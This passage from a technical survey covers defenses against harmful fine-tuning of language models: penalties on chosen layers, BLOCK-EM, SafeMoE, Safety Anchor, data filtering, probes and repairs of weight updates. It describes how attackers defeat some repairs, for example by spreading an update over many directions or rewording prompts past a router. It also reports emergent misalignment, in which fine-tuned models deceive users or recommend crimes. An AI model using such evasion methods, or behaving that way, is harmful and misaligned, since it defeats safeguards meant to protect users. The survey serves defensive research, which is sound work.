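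## Penalizing change at chosen layers instead of freezing them

The provider can let every layer train and add a penalty to the loss for the changes it wants to discourage, instead of freezing some layers and leaving the rest unrestricted. Results vary widely, mostly because the penalties measure different things.

### The general form

With a penalty, the training program minimizes

L_total = L_task + λ Σ c_l D_l

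where L_task is the ordinary loss on the customer's data and D_l measures how far layer l has moved from the original model. The factor c_l is 1 for the layers the provider wants to protect and 0 for the others, and λ sets how much a given movement costs.

Take a single weight θ that starts at 0. The customer's data pull it toward 1 with a loss of a(θ − 1)², and the penalty for moving is λθ². The total is smallest at θ = a/(a + λ):

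| Pull of the data, a | λ | Final weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 900 | 0.10 |

Freezing a layer is the limit of penalizing its changes as the penalty strength λ goes to infinity. With any finite λ, large enough gradients from the fine-tuning data will still move the weights. A penalty that nearly stops a weight from changing on ordinary data may therefore barely slow its change on harmful data.

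Like the mask m, the penalty can't be enforced on anyone who downloads the weights. It also does nothing about changes made before or after the provider's run. Li and colleagues surveyed fine-tuning security and found in their experiments that defenses confined to one phase rarely worked against attacks in another.

### Weights, activations or outputs

The simplest penalty grows with the distance between a layer's new and original weights. It requires no example prompts, but it penalizes a change that matters for refusal no more than any other change of the same size. The provider can restrict the penalty to weights that seem important for safety, but that choice still depends on the coordinates used to represent the weights.

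Suppose a neuron multiplies two inputs by the weights 3 and 1 and adds the results. Harmful prompts always produce the inputs (1, 1), so the neuron outputs 3 + 1 = 4 on them. If the provider protects only the first weight, training can change the second to −3 and bring the output to 0. If the provider instead protects the sum of the weights and lets their difference train, the output on harmful prompts stays at 4, and the neuron can still learn to respond differently to inputs such as (1, −1).

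Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, apply this idea to whole weight matrices. They find the main directions of the matrices' inputs on harmful prompts and refusals, express the weights in coordinates along those directions, and freeze the coordinates that most affect the loss on refusals. After ordinary fine-tuning, a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B averaged 53.84 on their measure of unsafe behavior under four kinds of attack prompt (lower is better). Freezing 10% of the original weights reduced this to 33.95, and freezing 50% reduced it to 18.43. Freezing 10% in the new coordinates reduced it to 14.67. These experiments freeze weights completely, but penalizing weight changes involves the same choice of coordinates.

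A penalty on activations compares the fine-tuned model's residual stream with the original model's at a chosen layer, on a chosen set of prompts. Only that layer and the ones below it affect the residual stream at that point, so the penalty's gradient reaches them but does not correct the layers above.

A penalty on outputs compares the two models' probabilities for the next token, usually by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

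KL(p‖q) = Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i)

Here p comes from the original model and q from the one in training. The penalty is 0 when p and q agree. It affects every layer, but it directly constrains the model only on the prompts the provider uses for the comparison.

### Slower training for chosen layers

A provider can also discourage change without a penalty by giving some parts of the model a smaller learning rate. In the masked update, this means setting m_l to a fraction such as 0.1 instead of 0 or 1. In *Towards Secure Tuning*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2024) chose the rates by testing which weight matrices a model needs in order to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

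They took 200 harmful requests and made each one harmless by replacing as few words as possible, so the two sets had nearly the same vocabulary. A simple classifier using the model's final hidden state separated the two sets with 97.5–100% accuracy in four Llama-2 and Vicuna models. They then zeroed half of a matrix at a time and measured how far the accuracy fell. Matrices in the lower layers mattered most, as did the two attention matrices that determine which tokens attend to which. Some matrices mattered only in combination. In Llama-2-7B, for example, damaging one attention matrix in layer 0 or in layer 1 had little effect, but damaging both had a large effect.

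The method searches the upper half of the network for a set of matrices that it can damage together without affecting the classifier. It trains those matrices at the normal rate and everything else more slowly. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this lowered the harmfulness of answers by an average of 1.45 points on a five-point scale and the attack success rate by 37.91% after training on general instructions. After training on mathematics, where there was less damage to prevent, the reductions were 0.40 points and 11.48%. Performance on the customer's task fell only slightly.

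All of this training data was benign, and there are two reasons to doubt that the method would withstand harmful data. First, a smaller learning rate slows a change but doesn't prevent it. If the gradient stays the same, ten steps at a tenth of the rate move a weight as far as one full step. Second, the matrices that the method trains fastest are in the upper half of the model, and an attack that trained only the top four layers made most of Llama-3.1-8B's answers unsafe. The classifier might not detect such an attack, because models that have stopped refusing can still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

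### Blocking the features behind emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations, as with the model that Drake and Eberstadt trained on insecure code. A model trained to give bad financial advice may likewise begin to deceive users or recommend crimes. This is broader than a loss of refusals, because the model may give harmful answers to innocent questions.

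Ustaomeroglu and Qu designed BLOCK-EM to prevent it by penalizing a few internal features at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They use layer 20, counting from 1, so the top layer is 32. To find the features, they use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of about 131,000. The procedure is as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model on bad financial advice until it becomes broadly misaligned.
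2. Run the original and misaligned models on 44 test prompts, and keep the 250 features that rose most and the 250 that fell most.
3. Push each feature in the original model to see whether misalignment appears, and push it the other way in the misaligned model to see whether misalignment goes away.
4. Keep the 20 features with the strongest effects that do not make more than 10% of answers incoherent.
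5. Start again from the original model and fine-tune it with a penalty on those features.

The penalty is one-sided. Let K⁺ be the features that rise with misalignment and K⁻ the ones that fall. If z_k is the current activation of feature k and z_k⁰ is its activation in the original model on the same text, then

L_block = average over answer tokens of [ Σ_(K⁺) max(0, z_k − z_k⁰)² + Σ_(K⁻) max(0, z_k⁰ − z_k)² ]

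Here is the calculation for one token and three invented features:

| Feature | Group | Original | Current | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | K⁺ | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.0009 |
| B | K⁺ | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |
| C | K⁻ | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.0004 |

Feature B has moved furthest, but in the harmless direction, so it adds nothing to the sum. The sum is 0.0013, and with λ = 1,000 this token adds 1.3 to the loss.

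Ordinary fine-tuning on the financial data raised misaligned answers from 0% to 40% on 29 prompts not used to choose the features. With λ = 1,000, the rate was 21%. With λ = 100,000, it was 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. Also freezing layers 21–32, so that they could not adapt around the penalty, reduced misalignment to 3% with almost no extra incoherence.

The features also reduced misalignment outside finance. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu reused the same 20 features in six domains, including law, careers and computer code, misalignment fell by an average of 93% relative to ordinary fine-tuning. But incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the training task fell by 4.14% in relative terms. The provider also has to run the original model alongside the one in training and needs a sparse autoencoder for the layer it wants to protect.

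In these experiments, a model performs well on its task when it gives the bad advice its training data taught. BLOCK-EM stops bad behavior from spreading beyond the training topic, but a customer who uploads bad financial advice still gets a model that gives such advice. The test is demanding because the model has to learn one bad habit without generalizing it. However, the experiments provide little direct evidence about whether a model trained on harmful requests would keep refusing them.

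The controls support the choice of features. Penalizing 20 random features had no effect, and penalizing the 20 that had changed most helped only partly, so here too the amount of change was a poor guide to causal importance. A KL penalty on the model's outputs lowered task performance more for the same reduction in misalignment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu obtained similar results with the full procedure on two smaller models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

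### Misalignment returns with longer training

The 93% figure comes from a single pass over the data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties and data that nobody had altered to get around the defense. In one run with λ = 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned after two passes, not far below the 40% from a single pass with no penalty, though the learning-rate schedules differed.

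The penalty stayed near zero throughout. The 20 features remained suppressed, but the behavior they had controlled came back, so a provider watching only the penalty would have had no warning.

The layers above 20 may have learned to produce misalignment from a harmless-looking state, much as upper layers learned compliance above a hard freeze. But misalignment also returned when those layers were frozen, so changes to them were not necessary. In the run that reached 32%, Ustaomeroglu and Qu then copied the original model's state at layer 20 into the misaligned model for every token it generated. Misaligned answers fell to zero, with no incoherent answers and only 2% refusals, although layers 21–32 kept their retrained weights. The misalignment therefore depended on something in the state that reached those layers.

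A second patching experiment replaced only the states for the prompt and then let the model answer normally. Replacing them in layers below 20 reduced misalignment more than replacing them at layer 20 or above. This evidence is weaker because the tokens the model generated could still carry the misalignment, but it also suggests that the change began in the lower layers.

The lower layers most likely learned to use other directions at layer 20 that had the same effect as the blocked features. When the researchers repeated their search on the retrained model, they found 20 new features with about 60% as much influence on misalignment as the original set. Penalizing a combined set of 100 features kept misalignment lower throughout the longer runs. A provider could keep adding features this way, but large sets tend to reduce performance on the customer's task, and combining a large set with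 a high λ can destabilize training.

### Penalizing routing in the upper half of a model

In mixture-of-experts models, a penalty can have a more specific target. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Earlier research found that harmful requests consistently activate particular experts and that disabling those experts makes a model less safe. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, found that fine-tuning changes which experts the router chooses for harmful requests, even when the fine-tuning data are benign.

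SafeMoE penalizes the KL divergence between the original and current routing probabilities at the last token of each of 100 harmful requests. If the original router split its probability 90–10 between two experts and fine-tuning made the split 50–50, the divergence would be 0.37. To save time, SafeMoE trains normally and applies the penalty in a separate round once per pass over the data. This round adds about 2% to the training time.

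The table gives harmful scores on a set of jailbreak test requests. The training data for the first four rows were 5,000 task examples and 500 harmful ones. The training data for gpt-oss-20b were 500 harmful examples alone.

| Model | Task | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | Summaries | 0% | 62% | 5% |
| OLMoE | Database queries | 0% | 64% | 17% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Summaries | 3% | 49% | 0% |
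| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Summaries | 0% | 70% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 2% | 84% | 7% |

Routing had changed most in the upper layers of OLMoE, so Kim and colleagues tried penalizing routing changes in only some of its 16 layers. Penalizing changes in layers 12–15 protected the model much better than doing so in lower layers, and penalizing them in layers 8–15 was about as safe as in all 16. They tested this on one model and one task and show the results in a chart without exact scores, so there could be a small difference in safety between penalizing layers 8–15 and penalizing all of them.

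The lower half still matters, because the router in layer 8 reads a state that layers 0–7 produce. A penalty on that router's decisions therefore also sends corrections down to those layers, whereas freezing layers 8–15 would leave them completely free to change. The result is about where to measure change, and it probably would not carry over to choosing which layers to freeze.

Another gap in SafeMoE is that its penalty preserves the routing to the safety-related experts but not what those experts do. When Kim and colleagues trained every weight of OLMoE, including the experts, the harmful score was 2% with the penalty and 58% without it. Ordinary harmful data evidently did not change the experts enough to defeat the defense. An attacker who deliberately changed the experts while leaving the routing intact would be a harder test.

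### Moving the penalty to the output

Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, argue that penalties inside the network fail for a general reason. A language model has far more parameters than it needs for any one behavior, so training can almost always find a harmful solution that satisfies the constraint. They tested this in three ways on Llama-3.1-8B:

- With a penalty on weight distance, the harmful score rose from 8% to 73% between steps 60 and 600, while the distance stayed almost constant (0.90 and 0.88). Harmless training moved the weights more than twice as far.
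- With a penalty on hidden states at every layer, the harmful score rose from 12% to 59% while the average drift stayed at about 35.
- When they confined each weight matrix's update to one random input direction, training still produced a harmful score above 65% in all eight attempts. The eight updates were almost perpendicular to each other.

The third test is the most persuasive, because eight random choices would not all have contained a harmful update if such updates were rare. The other two show only that particular distances are unsafe. A large enough λ would keep the model so close to the original that its answers could hardly change, but the model would then learn little from the customer's data.

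Lu and colleagues look for a place where training has no way around the constraint, and they choose the final hidden state. The model scores each possible next token t by

score(t) = h · w_t

where h is the final hidden state and w_t is a fixed list of numbers for that token. Suppose h is (2, 1), the first word of a refusal has w = (1, 0), and the first word of a compliant answer has w = (0, 1). The refusal wins by 2 to 1. However the earlier layers change, compliance can win only if the second number in h overtakes the first. Holding h close to (2, 1) prevents that.

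The method therefore stores the original model's final state at the end of a few harmful prompts, called anchors, and penalizes any departure from it:

L_safe = average over anchors of ‖h − h⁰‖²

The main experiments used eight anchors and mixed 10% harmful examples into four kinds of task data. These are the averages, including two rival methods that apply a constraint during fine-tuning:

| Method | What it constrains | Harmful score | Task score |
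|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Nothing | 70.7% | 78.1 |
| Lisa | Distance between weights | 52.5% | 73.5 |
| DeepAlign | Probabilities of the first few answer tokens | 25.1% | 76.0 |
| Safety Anchor | Final hidden state on harmful prompts | 5.7% | 78.2 |

On one task, Safety Anchor kept the harmful score to 7.3% with 300 harmful examples out of 1,000. The hard freeze of layers 0–17 in Llama-3.1-8B failed at 10 to 15 harmful examples. The comparison is not exact, because ordinary fine-tuning produced fewer unsafe answers in the Safety Anchor experiments than in the freezing ones, but the difference in the number of examples is very large. Safety Anchor also remained effective over 50 passes through the data and against a backdoor attack, where the harmful score was 66% without the defense and 4.7% with it.

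The penalty's effect depended heavily on its position. Counting layers from 1, the harmful score was 76.8% with the penalty at layer 2, 55.9% at layer 30 and 5.8% at layer 32, compared with 67.8% for no penalty. Two unpenalized layers at the top were enough to defeat the defense, which is consistent with the attacks that trained only the last two layers of the same model. Scale could explain part of the trend across the lower layers, because hidden states tend to grow toward the output and a fixed λ would then have less effect at lower layers.

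BLOCK-EM's results seem to conflict with Safety Anchor's. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found their penalty much weaker at layer 32 than at layer 20. However, the sparse autoencoder they used at layer 32 came from the base version of the model, so its features may have fitted poorly. BLOCK-EM also limits only a few features on the customer's training text, while Safety Anchor holds the whole final state in place on harmful prompts. The last layer may suit a penalty on the entire state even if it is a poor place to look for a few features that control misalignment.

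A single anchor, such as a question about making a bomb, protected the model almost as well as eight. Lu and colleagues attribute this to how the model represents harmful requests, whose final states were on average 2.5 from the anchor, compared with 6.8 for harmless prompts. But the harmless prompts came from a film-review task and look nothing like questions about bombs. Harmless questions with alarming words could be much closer to the anchor, and none of the four task scores measures whether the model starts refusing them.

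The attacks vary the number of harmful examples, the length of training and the use of a trigger, but none comes from an adaptive attacker who knows about the anchor and plans around it. The penalty applies to the state at the end of the prompt, which determines only the first token of the answer. Nothing in L_safe directly limits the rest, so a customer could choose data to change the later part of an answer. Ordinary harmful examples comply from the first word, so they push against the state that the anchor holds. The tutoring company's harmful forum conversations would probably do the same, and with perhaps 10 to 60 of them in 1,000, the data contains no more harmful examples than Safety Anchor has already withstood.

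## Using layers to screen data, detect damage and repair it

Freezing and penalties act while the customer's training job is running. A provider can also use its knowledge of layers before the job, to remove examples that erode refusal, and afterward, to look for damage and repair it. These methods work well on benign data and ordinary harmful data. Only one of the repairs below has been tested against attackers who designed their training to get around it, and one of those attackers defeated it completely.

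### Ranking the training examples

*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* describes a method called LARF for finding the harmless-looking examples that weaken refusal but pass an ordinary content filter. It reads the model at the layer whose strengthening increases refusals most, which is layer 13 in both Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B:

1. Collect some harmful requests, and pair each one with a harmful answer and with a refusal.
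2. Run both sets through the original model and average the layer's states at the end of the answers. This gives one reference state for compliance, r_unsafe, and one for refusal, r_safe.
3. Run each of the customer's examples through the model and record the state r at the end of its answer.
4. Compute score = cos(r, r_unsafe) − cos(r, r_safe).
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores.

An example with a similarity of 0.62 to the harmful answers and 0.50 to the refusals scores 0.12. One with similarities of 0.70 and 0.68 scores only 0.02, although it is closer to the harmful answers. Both reference sets contain the same requests, so the subtraction cancels much of what they share and leaves the difference between complying and refusing.

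To check the ranking, the researchers fine-tuned models on 1,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, another general instruction dataset. They then measured how often the models gave unsafe answers to requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful prompts.

| Model | Dataset | Before training | 1,000 random examples | 1,000 highest-scoring examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Alpaca | 9.5% | 15.0% | 35.5% |
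| Llama-3-8B | Dolly | 9.5% | 39.3% | 78.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca | 3.5% | 18.5% | 39.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dolly | 3.5% | 51.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alpaca | 6.0% | 11.0% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Dolly | 6.0% | 36.0% | 86.5% |

The score clearly identifies examples that do more damage than average. Training Llama-3.1-8B on the 1,000 lowest-scoring Alpaca examples reduced its unsafe answers to zero. LARF also takes little compute. Ranking Alpaca took half an hour on one GPU, compared with three hours on four GPUs for a rival gradient-based method.

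Removing the worst examples helped much less in a more realistic test. The researchers took 10,000 examples of coding, medical questions or mathematics, removed the 2,000 with the highest scores, and trained on the rest. Compared with removing 2,000 at random, this lowered the share of answers with the worst harmfulness rating by 0 to 6 percentage points, or 2.7 on average across nine combinations of model and task. For Qwen2.5-7B trained on code, the share was 31.5% rather than 37.5%. Most of the harm evidently comes from the other 8,000 examples, and the researchers say that filtering data cannot fully prevent it.

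The tutoring company has another reason for caution, which is that the examples LARF ranks highest tend to be long, point-by-point answers. In Alpaca, 872 of the top 1,000 for Llama-3.1-8B had this form, compared with 276 in an average 1,000. Good tutoring answers often have this form too, so a filter that drops a fifth of the conversations could remove many of the best explanations. Accuracy on the coding, medical and mathematics tasks hardly changed after filtering, but those datasets still had 8,000 examples left.

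### What a probe can see after training

After training, the provider wants to check whether the model still refuses. The linear probe described earlier is a poor way to do this, because it still ranked harmful prompts above benign ones in models that had almost stopped refusing.

A working monitor also needs a threshold, and the original one often failed after fine-tuning. Suppose the probe gives harmful prompts scores around 2 and benign prompts scores around −2, with the threshold at 0. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 3, harmful prompts score around −1 and benign ones around −5. The probe still ranks harmful prompts above benign ones, but it now labels them all benign. Lee and colleagues measured the original threshold's accuracy in 72 cases (six models, four layers in each and three training runs). Accuracy ranged from 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%, and was at most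 60% in 49 of the cases. It tended to be lower when the scores had shifted further.

A provider can reset the threshold without any harmful prompts by choosing the value that only 5% of benign prompts exceed. On new prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, this raised average accuracy from 60% to 71%, but a monitor with that accuracy would still make many mistakes.

Even a perfect probe couldn't certify that the model will refuse harmful prompts, because it only detects whether a prompt is harmful, which it could do almost as well in base models without safety training. The probe is better suited to blocking prompts while the model is in use. To measure damage, the provider can send the model harmful prompts and count the refusals, although this would miss a backdoor whose trigger the provider doesn't know.

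### Removing the largest directions of an update

A provider that has both the original and the fine-tuned weights can subtract one from the other to get the update ΔW for each matrix. The singular value decomposition then splits the update into simple pieces:

ΔW = s_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + s_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one pattern, v_j, in the layer's input and adds another, u_j, to the layer's output. The singular value s_j is the piece's strength. A LoRA update of rank 8 has at most eight pieces. If harmful training works mainly through the strongest ones, deleting them should restore refusal while preserving some of the model's ability to do the customer's task.

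Lee and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B after short attacks that trained only the attention matrices. Deleting the two strongest pieces of every update brought refusal back to 76–100%. Deleting two random pieces never brought it above 26%, but the random pieces were also smaller, so size may explain part of the difference. The repair did not make the models overcautious. In a wider test, three of the repaired models refused about 1% of harmless prompts containing alarming words, compared with 3.5% before the attack.

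The repair's success depended on how the attack trained the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, deleting two pieces restored 99% of the original refusal rate after the short attention-only attack. It restored 74% when the attack also trained the MLPs, and only 35% when the attack both trained the MLPs and ran longer. Neither change was meant to defeat the repair, and an ordinary customer might make both.

The two strongest pieces' share of the update's squared size rose from 50% in the shortest run to about 60% in the longest. But the whole update more than tripled in size, so what remained after deleting those two pieces was also roughly three times as large, and apparently large enough to keep the model compliant.

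An attacker who knew about the repair defeated it. This attacker could change the training objective as well as the data, and trained the update to spread its strength evenly over many directions, so the two strongest pieces held only 15% of its squared size. After the repair, the model still refused nothing, and 94–98% of its answers were unsafe. Another attacker repeatedly deleted the strongest pieces during training to force the harmful behavior to form elsewhere. That attack mostly failed. In the two runs where it removed refusal, the repair restored refusal to 72–94%.

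The provider of a fine-tuning service controls the training objective, so a customer cannot run the successful attack directly. However, an attacker can carry it out by training an adapter elsewhere and asking the provider to host it.

### A warning based on singular values

An evenly spread update looks unusual, so a provider might hope to recognize it. Lee and colleagues measured the spread with the participation ratio,

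PR = (Σ s_j²)² / Σ s_j⁴

which is 1 if a single piece carries everything and equals the number of pieces if all are equally strong. For an update with four pieces whose squared strengths are 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, it is 100/65.5, or about 1.5. If all four squared strengths are 2.5, it is 4. Dividing by the rank of the adapter gives a score between 0 and 1, which here would be 0.38 and 1.

They calibrated a detector on 75 harmless fine-tuning runs of Llama-3.1-8B, which scored at most 0.554. The spread-out attack scored about 0.97, and never below 0.80 when the attacker tried to look more normal, so the detector is reliable against this particular attack.

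The score was nearly useless for detecting other failed repairs. Deleting two pieces failed to repair the model in 14 cases. The score flagged the three spread-out attacks but missed the other 11, ten of which were ordinary harmful runs that had gone on too long or trained too many matrices. Longer runs concentrated the update more, which moved the score further from the alarm threshold as the repair got worse. A provider would learn more by testing refusal again after the repair.

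The number of pieces to delete is also hard to choose in advance. In adapters trained on mixtures of harmful and ordinary data, deleting four pieces restored refusal to at least 98% in all nine cases. Deleting one was enough in some cases, but neither the participation ratio nor the share held by the top two pieces predicted which ones. Deleting more than necessary could also remove some of what the adapter learned for the customer's task, because that is in the same update.

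### Comparing layers with the direction of alignment

Instead of deleting the strongest parts of an update, a provider can look for parts that conflict with alignment training. An earlier method called Safe LoRA does this by comparing the aligned chat model with the base model it came from. For each matrix that the adapter changes,

V = W_aligned − W_base

records what alignment training changed. The projection C = VVᵀ/‖V‖ keeps the part of an update that lies along those directions and reduces the rest. The test for each layer is

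ρ = cos(ΔW, CΔW)

If ρ is below a threshold τ, Safe LoRA treats the update as unsafe and replaces it with its projection.

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, use the same test but a gentler correction. They first train a separate adapter on harmful requests paired with safe answers. Where a layer fails the test, they blend the two updates:

ΔW_merged = α ΔW_task + (1 − α) ΔW_safe

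For example, suppose an update has two numbers, and C keeps the first and sets the second to zero. An update of (4, 3) has ρ = 0.8 and passes a threshold of 0.7, while an update of (3, 4) has ρ = 0.6 and fails. Safe LoRA would change the failing update to (3, 0), which discards the second number. If the safe adapter's update is (5, 0) and α is 0.8, SafeMERGE would change the failing update to (3.4, 3.2), which keeps most of the second number.

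The table gives the share of unsafe answers to a set of direct harmful requests after training on grade-school mathematics.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.0% | 27.8% | 10.2% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3% | 28.3% | 15.1% | 8.8% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 18.2% | 25.3% | 22.3% | 8.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.2% | 22.1% | 19.4% | 10.1% |

SafeMERGE either improved mathematics accuracy or kept it within half a point of the fine-tuned model's. Three of the merged models also gave fewer unsafe answers than the originals. This is possible because the safe adapter adds new safety training as well as restoring the old. The method merged 29 of the 64 adapted matrices in Llama-3.1-8B, but merging only eight helped considerably.

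Choosing layers by how far their weights had moved, instead of by the cosine, worked much worse. When Djuhera and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics accuracy fell from 78% to 42%, and 17.4% of answers were still unsafe.

The cosine also has a limitation, because it measures whether an update lies along the alignment directions but not which way it points. Reversing the sign of an update reverses its projection too, so ρ stays the same. In the toy example, (5, 0) and (−5, 0) both have ρ = 1, although one strengthens what alignment training did and the other undoes it. V also contains everything else that changed between the base and chat models, such as a more conversational style. Ordinary task training may mostly move weights outside these directions, in which case the test would find the layers worth correcting, but an attacker has no reason to follow that pattern.

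### Projection or simple shrinkage?

Djuhera and colleagues studied only accidental damage from benign tasks. In *NLSR*, Yi, Zheng and colleagues tested Safe LoRA against harmful data by fine-tuning an aligned Llama-3-8B on 1,000 examples, of which 1% to 30% were harmful. On average, 61.1% of answers were unsafe without a repair and 53.1% with Safe LoRA. Their own method, which copies safety-related neurons from an extra-safe reference model into the layers where those neurons have changed most, reduced this to 22.8%. When the task was mathematics and 5% of the data was harmful, Safe LoRA lowered accuracy from 51.0% to 27.2% and reduced unsafe answers only from 53.2% to 45.0%.

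A projection also makes the update smaller, which could restore refusal by itself, simply by bringing the model closer to the original. Lee and colleagues separated the two effects on Llama-3.1-8B. They projected every update in the style of Safe LoRA, then repeated the test with the updates shrunk to the same size but otherwise unchanged. These are the refusal rates after attacks with 100 harmful examples:

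| Attack | Projection | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, attention and MLP matrices | 88–96% | 48–78% |
| Ordinary, attention matrices only | 80–94% | 28–70% |
| Update spread over many directions | 94–98% | 94–98% |
| Strongest directions deleted during training | 92–94% | 92–94% |

The alignment directions clearly helped against the ordinary attacks, but shrinkage did just as well against the other two. Those two attacks produced updates less than half the size of an ordinary one, so there was less to undo. They were also designed to defeat the deletion of the strongest pieces, and the table has no results for an attacker who plans for projection.

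Projecting every update shrank each one to 8–17% of its original size. These adapters contained only harmful training, so there was no useful skill to lose, and deleting them would have restored the original model. Applying the projection only where ρ was below 0.7 left 17–31% of the size, but refusal recovered to 52–80% after the broader ordinary attack and to only 6–12% after the attention-only one. A customer who wants to keep a trained skill would need a setting mild enough to preserve it, and the milder settings repaired much less.

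### Repairing two layers and routing the prompts

SLDR, whose signed layer scores appeared earlier, avoids this trade-off by keeping the damaged model and repairing it only when a prompt seems harmful. After the customer's job, Zhang and colleagues train a small LoRA adapter on 100 harmful requests with safe answers. The adapter changes only the two layers with the highest and lowest scores, which are 13 and 12 in Llama-3.1-8B. A router then decides for each prompt whether to switch the adapter on:

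1. Run the prompt through the repaired model and record the state at the highest-scoring layer.
2. Compute its average cosine similarity to a set of harmful reference prompts and to a set of benign ones.
3. Subtract the benign average from the harmful one.
4. If the result is above 0, answer with the adapter on. Otherwise, answer with the customer's model unchanged.

If a prompt's average similarities are 0.71 and 0.64, their difference is 0.07 and the repaired model answers. The router uses reference states from the repaired model, so unlike the frozen probe, it does not depend on an outdated threshold.

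Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to classify film reviews, with 0% to 20% harmful examples in the data. SLDR lowered the average harmful score from 11.54% to 0.08%, while accuracy on the reviews stayed at about 92%. The score stayed at or below 0.4% even when all 1,000 training examples were harmful. Routing adds about 5% to the response time but improves accuracy on the customer's task. When that task was sorting news articles, accuracy was 84.3% with the router and 72.7% with the adapter always on.

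These attacks were fairly mild. With no defense, training on 1,000 harmful examples made only 36.7% of answers unsafe, whereas the 100-example attacks in the freezing experiments made more than 90% unsafe in the same model. The Mistral-7B tests are more demanding because ordinary fine-tuning led to a harmful score of 49.4%, and SLDR still reduced it to 0.1%.

The choice of layers seems to matter little. On Mistral, an adapter trained on the other layers instead of the selected two reduced the score to 0.2%. On Qwen2.5-7B, the score was 3.2% after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.9% with an adapter on the other layers and 0.2% with one on the selected pair. An adapter on the highest-scoring layer alone also reached 0.2% on Qwen, although Zhang and colleagues describe using both endpoints as essential. Training on refusals probably accounts for most of the reduction, and the main benefit of using two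 layers may be that the adapter is small.

The router is more important but has had easier tests. It separated direct harmful requests from news articles perfectly, but the two differ so much in vocabulary that a simple word filter might do nearly as well. When harmful requests were translated into Zulu, 61.5% of answers were unsafe with the repair and 66.8% without it. For jailbreak prompts shared online, the figures were 15.5% and 18.2%. The original model did about as badly on the Zulu prompts, so much of that weakness existed before fine-tuning.

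Any prompt that gets past the router reaches the unrepaired model. Innocent questions do too, which would be a problem if training had caused emergent misalignment. A model that gives dangerous advice in response to an ordinary question about money would keep doing so, because the router would correctly classify the question as benign.

### What the provider has to control

LARF requires control of the training data, which anyone who runs a fine-tuning job has. Merging, projection and the deletion of directions require the original and fine-tuned weights, but only until the repair is finished. The provider can then serve the repaired model like any other. However, the repair does not change any copy of the unrepaired adapter that a customer already has.

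A live probe and SLDR's router have to examine every prompt, so the provider must control the deployed model. If the provider hands over the model files, the customer can run the damaged model with the recovery adapter switched off. SLDR can therefore protect hosted models but not openly released ones.

Neither SLDR nor SafeMERGE has been tested against an attacker who knows how it works. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who can only upload data. They acknowledge that someone could write prompts that score below the router's threshold, but they did not test this. A customer who deliberately damaged a model would also send it prompts, and could reword a request until it passed the router. Djuhera and colleagues left out harmful training data and jailbreak prompts. An attacker who knew about SafeMERGE might look for data whose updates lie along the alignment directions but point the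 wrong way, since those would pass the cosine test, though nobody has shown that such data are easy to find.

The tutoring company doesn't face such an attacker. If its model refuses too few harmful requests after training, the provider could merge in a safe adapter and test both refusal and tutoring again, without repeating the training. SafeMERGE's results come from benign data, so the company should still filter out the harmful forum conversations first.

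## Hardening weights before an open release

All the defenses so far assume that the defender runs the training or serves the model. After a full open release the developer controls neither, so it has to make the weights slow, expensive or unrewarding to attack before it releases them.

Researchers call this property tamper resistance, where tampering means any change to a model's weights or internal activations that removes a safeguard. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) call a safeguard tamper-resistant if the model stays safe after a broad range of strong attacks by someone with a limited computing budget. They exclude attackers who could spend a significant fraction of the cost of pretraining, since those attackers could train an unsafe model of their own. The model also has to stay useful, because a developer could otherwise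 pass any safety test by overwriting the weights with noise.

Unlike the provider of a fine-tuning service, who chooses which layers to freeze, a developer preparing an open release chooses which layers to train harder. The developer hopes this will make the result difficult to undo with later training.

### Perturbing selected layers during safety training

Harmful fine-tuning shifts a model's hidden states. Vaccine, a method from 2024, prepares a model for this by simulating the shift during safety training. At each step, it finds the small change to the hidden states that would most disrupt the model's safe answers, adds that change, and trains the model to give the safe answers anyway.

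Vaccine perturbs every layer, which Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Vaccine*, found to be worse than perturbing some of them. In Llama-2-7B, the harmful score after a later attack was 23.75% when they had perturbed all 32 layers and 14.60% when they had perturbed only about the first 20. The last ten layers also had small gradients on harmful examples, so Liu and colleagues use gradient size to choose the layers:

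1. Run harmful requests with harmful answers through the model, and measure the size s_l of the gradient at each layer's hidden state.
2. Give each layer the probability p_l = s_l / Σ s.
3. At each training step, draw a few layers with these probabilities and freeze the rest for that step.
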